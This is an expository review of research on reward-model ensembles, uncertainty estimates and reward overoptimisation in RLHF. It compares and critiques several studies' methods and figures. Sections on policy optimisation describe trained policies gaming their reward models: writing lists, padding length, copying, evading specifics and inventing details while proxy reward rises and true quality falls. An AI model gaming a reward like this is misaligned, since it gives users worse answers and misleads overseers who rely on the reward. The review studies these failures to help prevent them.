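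The explanation uses a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. When many models' scores are averaged, the feature's influence is proportional to p. When their weights are averaged, the feature passes through two averaged layers, each carrying it at strength p, so its influence is proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then outweighs one that 20% learn by about 20 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 when scores are averaged. Features that help a model memorise wrong labels tend to differ between runs, so weight averaging suppresses them more than score averaging does. The argument does not cover mistakes that annotators make consistently, since every run can learn them.

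### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model may be unsure about a pair of responses for two reasons. People may disagree about which response is better (aleatoric uncertainty), in which case more training data will not make the next person's choice predictable. Or the model may have seen too few similar comparisons. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it.

A predicted probability near 50% can reflect variation in human preferences or the model's lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement between ensemble members is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. If five members all predict 50%, they agree that the pair is a close call. If their predictions range from 10% to 90%, the training data did not determine the answer. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) represents variation in human preferences by having a single reward model predict a distribution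 of scores, and uses differences between several such models to indicate a lack of knowledge.

### Does disagreement show where the ensemble is wrong?

Gleave and Irving, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensemble disagreement by using it to choose which comparisons to label. If disagreement shows where a reward model has more to learn, labelling the comparisons with the most disagreement should improve the model faster than labelling random ones.

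One experiment trained reward models with 417 million parameters on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. All members of the ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, each with a different random final layer. Each member also ignored a random half of the comparisons and gave the other half double weight. At each step, the procedure drew 16 pairs of summaries at random and revealed the human label for one pair, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One method picked the pair with the greatest variance between the members' predictions. Another picked a member at random and chose the pair to which it gave the highest reward. A third ignored disagreement between members and picked the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. None of the three methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing pairs at random.

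The failure could have come from poor uncertainty estimates, a poor rule for using them, or comparisons that were roughly equally informative. To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They sampled new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the true probability. The Spearman correlation between this error and the disagreement among ensemble members was 0.25 with three members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42. The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated against human labels, so good calibration does not guarantee that disagreement is informative.

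A correlation of 0.36 is low, but even perfect uncertainty estimates would not bring it close to 1. Suppose, in a calculation that is not from the paper, that each prediction has a normally distributed error and the ensemble knows the exact standard deviation of that error. The error is a random draw, so some highly uncertain predictions will happen to be accurate. If the standard deviation typically varies between comparisons by a factor of 2, its correlation with the size of the error (both on logarithmic scales) is about 0.53, and if it typically varies by a factor of 1.5, about 0.34. The failure to beat random labelling is therefore stronger evidence against these ensembles than the correlation is.

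Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members alike. Gleave and Irving did not test this explanation by varying the pretraining. Christiano and colleagues' work on robots and Atari games gives it some support. Their networks did not share a pretrained language model, and according to Gleave and Irving, choosing comparisons by disagreement saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks. However, those tasks were so different from Gleave and Irving's that pretraining may not explain the difference in results.

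The paper suggests that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough. This seems unlikely if shared pretraining is the cause. The typical error in estimating the variance between members is as large as the variance itself with three members, but only 22% of it with 42. Adding thousands more would make the estimate of disagreement more precise, but would not make disagreement a better predictor of the reward models' errors.

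Even a weak uncertainty signal can help decide which pairs to send to another judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, Xu and colleagues (2025) send uncertain pairs to an expensive language-model judge and leave the rest to an ordinary reward model. On reward-model benchmarks, this was significantly more accurate than sending the same number of random pairs to the judge. Suppose a reward model is 90% accurate on the half of pairs where its uncertainty is low and 60% accurate on the rest, while the judge is 85% accurate on both. Sending a fifth of all pairs to the judge raises overall accuracy by 2 points if the pairs are random and by 5 points if they all come from the uncertain half. The advantage shrinks if the judge is also less accurate on the uncertain pairs.

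### Four methods compared in RewardUQ

Most studies of uncertainty in reward models use one method with one set of design choices. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four methods under the same conditions, only two of which are ensembles in the usual sense.

- **Several heads:** 20 small heads, each with two layers of 128 units, score the representation from a fixed language model.
- **LoRA adapters:** eight adapters of rank 16 each have their own linear head.
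- **Dropout:** the method uses a policy trained directly on preferences. The reward is based on how much more likely the trained policy is to write a response than the original policy was. Twenty random dropout patterns give 20 versions of this reward.
- **Bayesian linear head:** one linear head scores the representation from a fixed language model, and a formula gives the uncertainty of each score.

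For the Bayesian head, the uncertainty of a response with representation z is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum is over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty is low in directions along which many training pairs differ. If 10,000 pairs differ only by one unit along some direction, a response one unit along that direction has an uncertainty of about 0.01. With λ = 0.01, a response one unit along a direction in which no training pair differs has an uncertainty of 10.

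Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The coefficient β is 2 for the heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A prediction is confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With β = 2, a response that scores 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2 has an interval from 1.1 to 1.9. If the other response scores 0.4 with an uncertainty of 0.3, its interval ends at 1.0 and the prediction is confident. If that second uncertainty is 0.4 instead, the interval ends at 1.2 and the prediction is unconfident.

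Without centring, the members' arbitrary constants would widen these intervals and could make a prediction unconfident even when every member agrees on it.

### The ranking score

Each prediction is right or wrong and confident or unconfident. A good method makes many confident correct predictions and few confident mistakes. RewardUQ combines these aims in a ranking score:

score = CT / (A + α(1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + αA).

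Here A is accuracy, CT is the share of all comparisons with confident, correct predictions, and CF is the share with confident, wrong predictions. With α = 0, the score compares how often correct predictions are confident with how often wrong predictions are confident, and ignores accuracy. With α = 1, it is CT − CF. The researchers chose α = 0.2. In the example below, two reward models are each 80% accurate on 1,000 comparisons.

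| | Selective model | Always confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 500 | 800 |
| Unconfident and right | 300 | 0 |
| Confident and wrong | 60 | 200 |
| Unconfident and wrong | 140 | 0 |
| Score with α = 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Score with α = 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Score with α = 1 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Which model scores higher depends on α. At α = 0.2, the selective model is only slightly ahead, although it makes far fewer confident mistakes. A model that is always confident and 90% accurate would score 0.62, higher than both. A higher ranking score may therefore reflect better accuracy rather than confidence that better tracks the model's errors.

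The framework also measures calibration, both for the predicted probabilities and for their upper and lower bounds. The error for a bound is how far the observed rate falls outside it. If a method predicts that people will choose a response between 70% and 90% of the time and they choose it 65% of the time, the error is 5 points. A method that always predicted between 0% and 100% would have no bound error, so this measure should be read with the number of confident predictions.

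### Results on RewardBench

The researchers trained each method on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (about 77,000), and the data for Tulu 3 8B (about 273,000). They chose the settings on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. The base models were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Because of the computation involved, the researchers used LoRA adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

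The Bayesian head, which is not an ensemble, had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the 20-head ensemble with UltraFeedback. The base model mattered more than the method. With a general Qwen3 base, the two methods that leave the language model fixed scored lower than LoRA adapters and dropout. The two fixed-model methods improved greatly with a Skywork base, which had already learned to represent the features that matter for preferences.

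In the appendix, Skywork bases raised both accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions. Some of the advantage may come from tuning to RewardBench. The comparison also doesn't measure how much accuracy an ensemble adds over a single member, because it only compares the four methods with one another.

The ranking score improved by less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Confident mistakes declined more slowly than confident correct predictions increased. For example, if a larger model reduced total mistakes from 250 to 150 per 1,000 but confident mistakes only from 100 to 90, the share of its mistakes made confidently would rise from 40% to 60%. The calibration results are more mixed. Of two Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller made more predictions near 50% but was slightly overconfident when it was sure.

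Calibration was otherwise reasonable. The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10, and the error for the bounds below 0.04. But the error for the bounds rose sharply for the 20-head ensemble on the general Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that larger models can lead to unstable overfitting.

### Responses unlike the test set

*RewardUQ* left out policy optimisation so that differences in reinforcement learning would not obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. But an estimate that works on RewardBench may fail on an optimised policy's responses, because optimisation changes which errors are common.

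Suppose a reward-model ensemble overrates 100 of 1,000 test responses. Only some members overrate 80 of these, so the members disagree, while all of them overrate the other 20. Disagreement therefore reveals 80% of the errors. A policy that learns to seek high scores and avoid disagreement will write fewer responses like the 80 and more like the 20. If it eventually writes only the second kind, disagreement will reveal none of the ensemble's errors on its responses, even though the ensemble hasn't changed.

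Another limitation of methods that use a fixed language model is that they assign the same score and the same uncertainty to responses the model represents identically. A false answer can therefore receive low uncertainty, however much preference data the heads were trained on.

Zhai and colleagues found that disagreement within ordinary LoRA ensembles rose quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point, up to a KL divergence of about 50. This made it hard to distinguish good responses from the overoptimised ones that appeared between about 50 and 100. With adapters trained to differ, disagreement rose more gradually over the whole range. The two results describe different responses, because each policy was trained against the ensemble that scored it. They also show only that disagreement grows with distance from the starting policy, and an unfamiliar response can be good. Zhai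 and colleagues acknowledge that penalising uncertainty can be too conservative, particularly for high-quality responses that are only slightly unusual.

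## What ensembling changes under policy optimisation

An ensemble that is barely more accurate than its members on held-out comparisons can still lead to a better policy, because optimisation favours responses that a single reward model overrates. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that a conservative ensemble practically eliminates overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues, however, found in the same year that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but cannot correct errors that all their members make.

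### Five fine-tuning seeds and synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies on these labels and on a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" reports results for best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, optimising against a five-member ensemble gave a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average from optimising against each member alone. With flipped labels, the gain was up to about 75% (the paper's abstract says 70%). Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalising their variance prevented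 overoptimisation with both clean and flipped labels. Taking the mean prevented it only with clean labels; with flipped labels, the gold reward rose and then fell.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero of the gold reward is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be a gain of 21%. The paper's appendix gives a clearer measure, the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the ensemble's response to a single reward model's. The variance penalty's win rate was 57.2% with clean labels and 58.2% with flipped ones, so the gains of 30% and 75% reflect nearly the same advantage on a typical prompt. With flipped labels, the win rate was 57.8% for the mean and 58.3% for the minimum, so despite its decline, the mean was only slightly behind the other two methods at n = 12,500.

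The choice of rule mattered more with PPO. In runs with flipped labels and the smallest proxies, the policy trained on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with policies trained on single reward models, and the policy trained with the variance penalty won 59.0%. With the largest proxies, they won 56.2% and 63.1%. The standard deviations are about 3 points.

Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the final gold reward. A single reward model trained on flipped labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricts the policy much more, and the final gold reward was then clearly lower.

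Disagreement between the ensemble members during PPO may explain why the mean did worse. With flipped labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that some members scored far higher than others did.

These results held for a wide range of penalty coefficients. Four-member ensembles did noticeably better than three-member ones, and a fifth member usually added little. When the researchers extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles' gold reward stayed near its peak. They conclude that ensembles remove the need to stop training early. That is a strong claim to base on one proxy size and one KL coefficient, because a KL-penalised policy eventually stops moving away from its starting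 point however long training continues.

The sample answers also show how much a gold model can miss. One prompt asks for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model correctly names Seattle–Tacoma International Airport, then repeats at length that it is a major hub. The policies trained on the ensemble's minimum and with the variance penalty name the same airport with less repetition, but the first places it 43 miles from the city and the second 70 miles east of it. The airport is about 14 miles south of the centre. Coste and colleagues describe these two answers as strong, and they do read better, but the ensembles did not stop the policies from inventing details.

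### Equally accurate models that choose different responses

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and between answers in the Anthropic helpfulness dialogues. For a third task, they used labelled examples to train models to judge whether a news summary is consistent with its source.

The 25 T5 reward models for each task and size had very similar held-out accuracies. On Reddit summaries, the models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Across all tasks and sizes, the largest standard deviation was 1.2 points. But the models often ranked different responses highest in best-of-n sampling. The table gives results for the same 3-billion-parameter models. Its last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show how much of the selecting model's reward gain remained when the other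 models scored the selected summaries.

| n | Same choice, shared pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining | Gain confirmed, shared pretraining | Gain confirmed, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 90% | 76% |
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 89% | 76% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 89% | 76% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 89% | 76% |

At n = 16, two models with different pretraining chose different summaries 60% of the time, compared with 94% for random choices. Some disagreement is harmless, because a large sample contains many summaries of similar quality. The disagreement rate is therefore less informative than the share of the gain that other models confirm. Models with different pretraining confirmed only about three quarters of the gain, so at least part of it depended on which model selected the summaries.

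The confirmed share of the proxy's gain hardly changes with n. Independent, normally distributed errors would produce this pattern, because they make the proxy overstate every gain by the same proportion. Up to n = 64, then, these models overstate the gain by a steady proportion, and the actual gain does not decline.

Models that shared pretraining with the selecting model confirmed more of the gain, but they are also more likely to share its errors, so their agreement does not make them better judges. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same point about the Anthropic researchers' test, which used reward models trained on separate halves of the data.

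Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings agreed less as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models had different pretraining.

### Policy results with human preference data

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles with single models using a larger T5 reward model as the judge. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this judge scored the selected response above an ordinary response from the starting policy. Each ensemble in the table averages the scores of five members. The results are for n = 64 on summaries and n = 32 on dialogues.

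| Task and size of each member | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogues, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogues, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogues, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

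Pretrain ensembles, whose members differ in their pretraining, did best throughout. On summaries, five 770-million-parameter members almost matched a single 3-billion-parameter model, but the ensemble has 3.85 billion parameters in total, so it takes somewhat more computation to score a response. Five of the smallest members, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, did much worse than a single 770-million-parameter model. Developers who can obtain a larger pretrained model may therefore get more from it than from an ensemble of small ones.

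The aggregation rules performed similarly, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. With the largest members, taking the minimum reduced the pretrain ensemble's win rate on summaries from 90.0% to 88.3%. The cautious rules did slightly better only on summaries with the smallest members.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies further and produced actual declines. The next table gives the judge's average reward for summaries from policies trained on single reward models or on the mean of an ensemble. A lower KL coefficient lets the policy change more.

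| Size of each member | Reward model | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 0.03 | Coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220 million | Finetune ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220 million | Pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | Single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770 million | Finetune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770 million | Pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
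| 3 billion | Single | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3 billion | Finetune ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3 billion | Pretrain ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

When the coefficient fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the reward dropped for every kind of reward model with 220 million parameters. With 770 million, it dropped for single models and the finetune ensemble but kept rising for the pretrain ensemble. With 3 billion, it rose for all three. Making the members more varied or larger therefore delayed the decline. The table compares policies trained with equal coefficients, which can reach different KL divergences. In plots of reward against divergence, the pretrain ensembles did better than the finetune ensembles.

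The T5 judge was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models, so it may share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, to compare responses from the policies trained or selected with the largest reward models. Its comparisons also favoured the ensembles over single models. But with reinforcement learning, they showed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge's had, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point.

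### Failures that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies acquired during reinforcement learning. They trained some policies against single 770-million-parameter reward models and others against a pretrain ensemble that averaged the rewards from models of that size.

In the dialogues, the policies came to write many answers as lists. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data are lists. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. On Reddit posts, the length of the ensemble policy's summaries doubled, as did the longest passage they shared with the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but optimisation pushed both far beyond anything in the data.

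Training for factual consistency had the opposite effect on length. The news summaries quickly became shorter and included fewer numbers. A summary that makes few specific claims is unlikely to contradict its source, so all the ensemble members scored the same evasive style highly. Ensembles improved the results on this task only slightly, and it made little difference whether the members shared pretraining.

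The evidence for a shared error is stronger for length and missing numbers than for lists, because only three of the members produced lists at about the ensemble's rate. The examples of these failures also all use the mean. Taking the minimum might have reduced the lists if the other members rewarded them less, but it could not have corrected the habits that every member rewarded.

Ensemble members from different model families can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy to solve school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models gave to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was good. The four were the policy and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the average reward kept rising.

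Averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule. If three models give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives 29%, so a low probability from one model could have lowered the reward considerably. The evaluators were prompted language models, not trained reward models, so the result does not carry over exactly to reward-model ensembles. But the answers were checkable, so the evidence of a decline does not depend on another model's ratings.

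### Why members extrapolate alike

Eisenstein and colleagues explain why ensemble members share failures by looking at where their scores differ. Members trained with different seeds learn slightly different boundaries between better and worse responses, so they disagree about responses near those boundaries. Optimisation moves the policy away from the boundaries, towards responses that all the members score highly. The training data may contain nothing similar to these responses, but the members extrapolate in the same direction, so their agreement looks like confidence.

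A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how this defeats most aggregation rules. Suppose that each member adds a fixed amount to the score for every 100 characters by which a summary exceeds the usual length. The amount averages a across the members and has a standard deviation of s. For a summary L hundred characters longer than usual, the length contributes

mean: aL

mean minus standard deviation: (a − s)L

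mean minus λ times the variance: aL − λs²L².

If a = 0.5 and s = 0.1, subtracting the standard deviation reduces the bonus for length by a fifth. The bonus still grows without limit, because the members' disagreement and their shared error both grow in proportion to the extra length. The minimum also grows without limit if every member gives longer summaries higher scores. Only the variance penalty eventually reverses the incentive. With λ = 0.5, it does so at L = a/(2λs²) = 50, which is 5,000 characters longer than usual.

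People preferred slightly longer summaries in the human comparisons, which explains why all members might favour length. The comparisons do not directly explain the preference for lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Lists may resemble other features that people liked, or the members may have acquired the preference from pretraining, since even the members of a pretrain ensemble all learned from samples of the same collection of web pages.

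*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close to the gold reward on the starting policy's responses, the improvement from optimising the proxy carries over to the gold reward. It then derives how quickly an average of reward models from different training runs converges to the average of all the runs that the same procedure could produce. If most of those runs overrate long summaries, their average does too, so adding models to the ensemble cannot remove the error.

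### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | A gold model's choices, with none or 25% flipped | Human preferences for Reddit summaries and dialogues |
| Judge of the policies | The same gold model | A larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, and PaLM 2 |
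| Differences between members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed, or pretraining seed |
| Size of members | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 220 million to 3 billion |
| Largest n | 12,500 | 64 for summaries, 32 for dialogues |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually 3,000 steps, with the reward tracked throughout | 20,000 steps at each of several KL coefficients |
| Most successful rules | Minimum and variance penalty | Usually the mean |

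The labels probably matter most. Randomly flipping a label has nothing to do with what the response says, so it introduces no consistent bias. Ensemble members that start from different seeds can fit these errors differently, and a cautious rule for combining their scores then removes many of them. Human labellers, however, make consistent mistakes that every member can learn. In the synthetic experiment, the gold model both supplies the labels and scores the policies, so its consistent mistakes count as correct, and an ensemble that learned them all perfectly would appear to have no errors.

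The diversity of the ensemble members does not explain Coste and colleagues' more optimistic result. They varied only the fine-tuning seed, which produced the weaker kind of ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. More diverse ensembles might have done even better on the gold reward.

The studies also stop training differently. Coste and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence during a single run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy mid-run may not yet have the best reward attainable at its current divergence. They train each policy for a fixed number of steps, roughly enough for convergence, at different KL coefficients. Their weakest penalties caused clear declines with small reward models. The coefficients are not comparable between the studies because the reward models' scores may have different scales.

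Despite these differences, ensembles usually give better policies than single reward models across the studies. The studies differ on what problems remain after ensembling. Coste and colleagues' judge could detect random errors in the proxies but not errors in the human preferences behind the gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the responses for changes in style.

### LoRA adapters and multiple heads

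Keeping several reward models in memory during PPO is a burden even with LoRA ensembles, according to *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). Researchers have therefore tested whether ensembles that use less memory protect a policy from reward overoptimisation equally well.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, a summarisation policy trained on the mean reward from five diverse adapters was still significantly overoptimised. Adding a penalty for disagreement among the adapters eliminated the overoptimisation. The penalised policy had a lower proxy reward but a higher gold reward, in an experiment with four random seeds. The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages unfamiliar responses, whether good or bad. The result agrees with Coste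 and colleagues' finding that the mean can fail where a more cautious rule works. In both studies, however, a larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results.

Ahmed and colleagues used the lowest score from their three-headed reward model to train a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 15 passes through the prompts. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold model scored the policy. With an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. With the three-headed model, it declined less, and the result was similar to that with three separate reward models. The results are averages over three seeds.

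This is surprising if heads on one network end up nearly identical, as they should after enough training. One possible explanation is that the multi-head model trained for one pass over the preferences and the separate members for three, so the heads had less time to become alike and the network had less opportunity to overfit. The experiment does not separate these effects from the benefit of taking a minimum. Ahmed and colleagues also limited the ensembles to three members because, they say, earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth. But Coste and colleagues, whose work they cite, report a noticeable gain from the fourth.

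Fu and Xue report that Zhang and colleagues compared the two designs directly and found LoRA ensembles more effective against overoptimisation than several linear heads. This result is expected if diversity protects the policy, because adapters can change how each member processes a response.

### Merged experts and averaged weights

Fu and Xue compared their merged mixture-of-experts model with ordinary ensembles, using a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama policy. Each ensemble had four members with different seeds and used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. They also included WARM, which averages reward models' weights, with three members trained at different learning rates. All the reward models were trained on the same human preferences, including the 13-billion-parameter model that provided the gold reward.

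With an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose early in PPO and then collapsed. With the merged model, it peaked higher and then declined, but still ended well above where it ended with the ordinary model. The versions that activated four or six experts during training generally had a higher gold reward than the ensembles and WARM.

GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, also compared the policies' answers. The results below are for the six-expert version.

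| Opponent: policy trained with | Merged experts won | Tied | Merged experts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The advantage over the ensemble mean is only 4.4 points, and if the test used 800 prompts, the margin of error would be about ±4.3 points. The four-expert version lost to the mean, 17.1% to 11.8%. The result also depended on the weight of the always-active expert. When Fu and Xue reduced this weight from 0.75 to 0.1, the proxy reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell.

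The mean was the hardest of the three ensembles to beat, as Eisenstein and colleagues' results with human preferences might suggest. This is only indirect evidence, because the ensembles were not compared directly with each other. If Fu and Xue did not centre the members' scores, the arbitrary constants in them would also have handicapped the minimum and the variance penalty but not the mean.

The reward models were weak. In a separate accuracy test, an ordinary TinyLlama reward model agreed with only 44.6% of the human choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data, which is worse than guessing. Merging or ensembling raised this to between 54% and 58%. Improvements over such a poor starting point may be weak evidence of what would happen with a well-trained reward model.

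### Treating uncertain differences as ties

Uncertainty can also change the reward without lowering the scores of unusual responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses dropout to estimate how uncertain a single reward model's scores are, then groups responses with similar scores and gives every response in a group the same reward. This is meant to stop a policy from learning to prefer one of several equally good answers.

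One prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers. One reward model scored Djokovic at −1.3, Farah at −19.3, and Jack Sock, who did not win that year, at −18.8. Grouping scores could remove harmless differences between correct answers, but it could not by itself put Farah above Sock.

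Their theory shows why ordinary accuracy does not detect this problem. Suppose that true quality comes in whole steps of size s, and a reward model's score is that quality plus noise always smaller than s/2 in magnitude. The model then scores every better response above every worse one. But it also gives different scores to responses of equal quality, so a policy can raise its reward by learning whatever produces the noise. Grouping the scores with suitable boundaries removes these differences and keeps the correct ordering.

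Viswanathan and colleagues report that grouping rewards led to less overoptimisation and better policies. In one simulation they added a stylistic bonus to a reward for following instructions. Training on the combined score improved style but worsened instruction following, and grouping prevented this. On tests of instruction following and mathematics, grouping was never significantly worse than using the original scores and was often much better. But the method depends on dropout, one of the techniques that Eisenstein and colleagues say may miss errors far from the training data.

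### Conservative training before optimisation

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy is less safe when it starts closer to familiar responses. This would be surprising if ensembles fail because the policy moves too far from those responses. The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B on preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They used values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379 for β, the coefficient that controls how strongly DPO keeps the policy near its starting point. They then optimised each resulting policy against the mean of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models trained on different resamples of the data. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, served as the true reward.

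At each step they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward. The positive differences over the run added up to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing β. They conclude that more conservative initial training causes more overoptimisation later.

The experiment is too weak to support this. It has only three settings, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Three unrelated results would fall in increasing order one time in six, so the paper's claim of p < 0.05 for this ordering cannot be right. The KL penalty in the second stage also increases with β, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the first stage. The experiment also included no policy trained against a single reward model, so the results do not show whether the ensemble helped.

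The measure is unreliable. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million. This would happen if the policy answered no questions correctly in the first batch, because the formula then divides later accuracy by a constant of about 0.0000001, and an accuracy of 36% would be enough to produce the figure. A negative difference means that accuracy rose more than the proxy reward, each relative to its starting value, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret the mostly negative differences as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance. Their total excludes all negative differences.

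The proposed mechanism does not fit the data well either. According to the paper, a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But all three policies had nearly the same entropy (how varied their word choices are), and the most conservative policy's responses were the closest to the training data. Disagreement between the reward models did rise slightly with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test more values of β and other models to generalise the finding.

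### Model sizes and human judges

These comparisons evaluated the optimised policies using larger reward models, language-model judges and mathematics problems with known answers. None used human judges, so they do not show whether people would prefer the optimised policies, even though some of the reward models were trained on human preferences.

The policies were also small by current standards. Coste and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues, and Fu and Xue used policies with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Sahoo and colleagues used the largest policy, Qwen3-14B, but that experiment did not compare an ensemble with a single reward model. A more capable policy might find shared errors that these policies missed, while stronger reward models might have fewer shared errors, and it is unknown which effect would be larger for current large models.
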